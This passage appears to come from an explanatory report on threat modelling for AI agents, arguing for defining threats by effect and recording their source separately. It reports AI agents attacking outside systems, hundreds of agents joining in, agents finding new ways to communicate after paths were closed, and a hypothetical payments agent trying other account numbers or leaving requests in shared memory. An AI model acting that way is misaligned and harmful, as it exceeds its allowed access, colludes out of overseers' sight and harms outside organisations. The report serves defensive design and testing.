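### A rogue-agent class, or threats defined by effect

A fourth class for rogue agents would cover the OpenAI incident, and both of OWASP's lists already have such an entry. It would prompt teams to consider what their agents might do without an attacker. After an incident, it would lead investigators to examine the agents' tasks and training instead of searching for an intruder. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to investigate serious cases this way, including the agents' "motives" and how they arose.

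However, establishing a motive before choosing a label may take a long time, and the published accounts of the OpenAI case still conflict. "Rogue" also suggests malice, but a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's report told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The word is even less apt for a Claude model that believed it was in a simulation.

It also wrongly suggests that there is one bad agent to remove. When the attack began, 533 agents had been on OpenAI's message board for at least four hours, and over 90% of them joined in.

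A threat model can instead define a threat by its effect, regardless of who or what causes it. "An agent reaches a system outside its task" would cover all the incidents here, and a defender could act on it before knowing the cause. Hugging Face similarly contained the attack, reported it to law enforcement and disclosed it publicly before it knew who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The attackers were outsiders to Hugging Face, so whether an incident has an outside attacker depends on whose system the threat model describes.

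A lasting repair has to address more than the effects. OpenAI closed the vulnerable paths in early July, but the impossible tasks remained, and agents found another way to communicate within a day of the restart.

It is better to define the threat by its effect and record the source separately, as an outsider, another agent, the agents' own pursuit of a task, an operator mistake, or unknown. The fourth sorting question then becomes "What caused the departure?" If the source is marked "unknown", a defender can still block the path while the investigation continues.

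In the accounts-payable assistant's threat register, the mail reader's entry would become "money goes to an account not listed in the supplier database". The gateway blocks that payment whether a planted instruction caused it or an agent went too far in trying to finish its task.

The company would have to change its tests too, because planting instructions only tests how the agents respond to an attacker. It could also tell the assistant to clear every invoice by Friday and include one that the assistant cannot legitimately pay. The assistant should stop and tell the clerk. If the payments agent tries other account numbers, or the agents start leaving each other requests in the shared memory, filtering incoming mail would not fix the problem.

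The test should use the same instructions and software as the working system. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, giving a model the instructions and software from one of the company's commercial products cut the model's tendency to attack outside systems to less than 1% of the earlier level.
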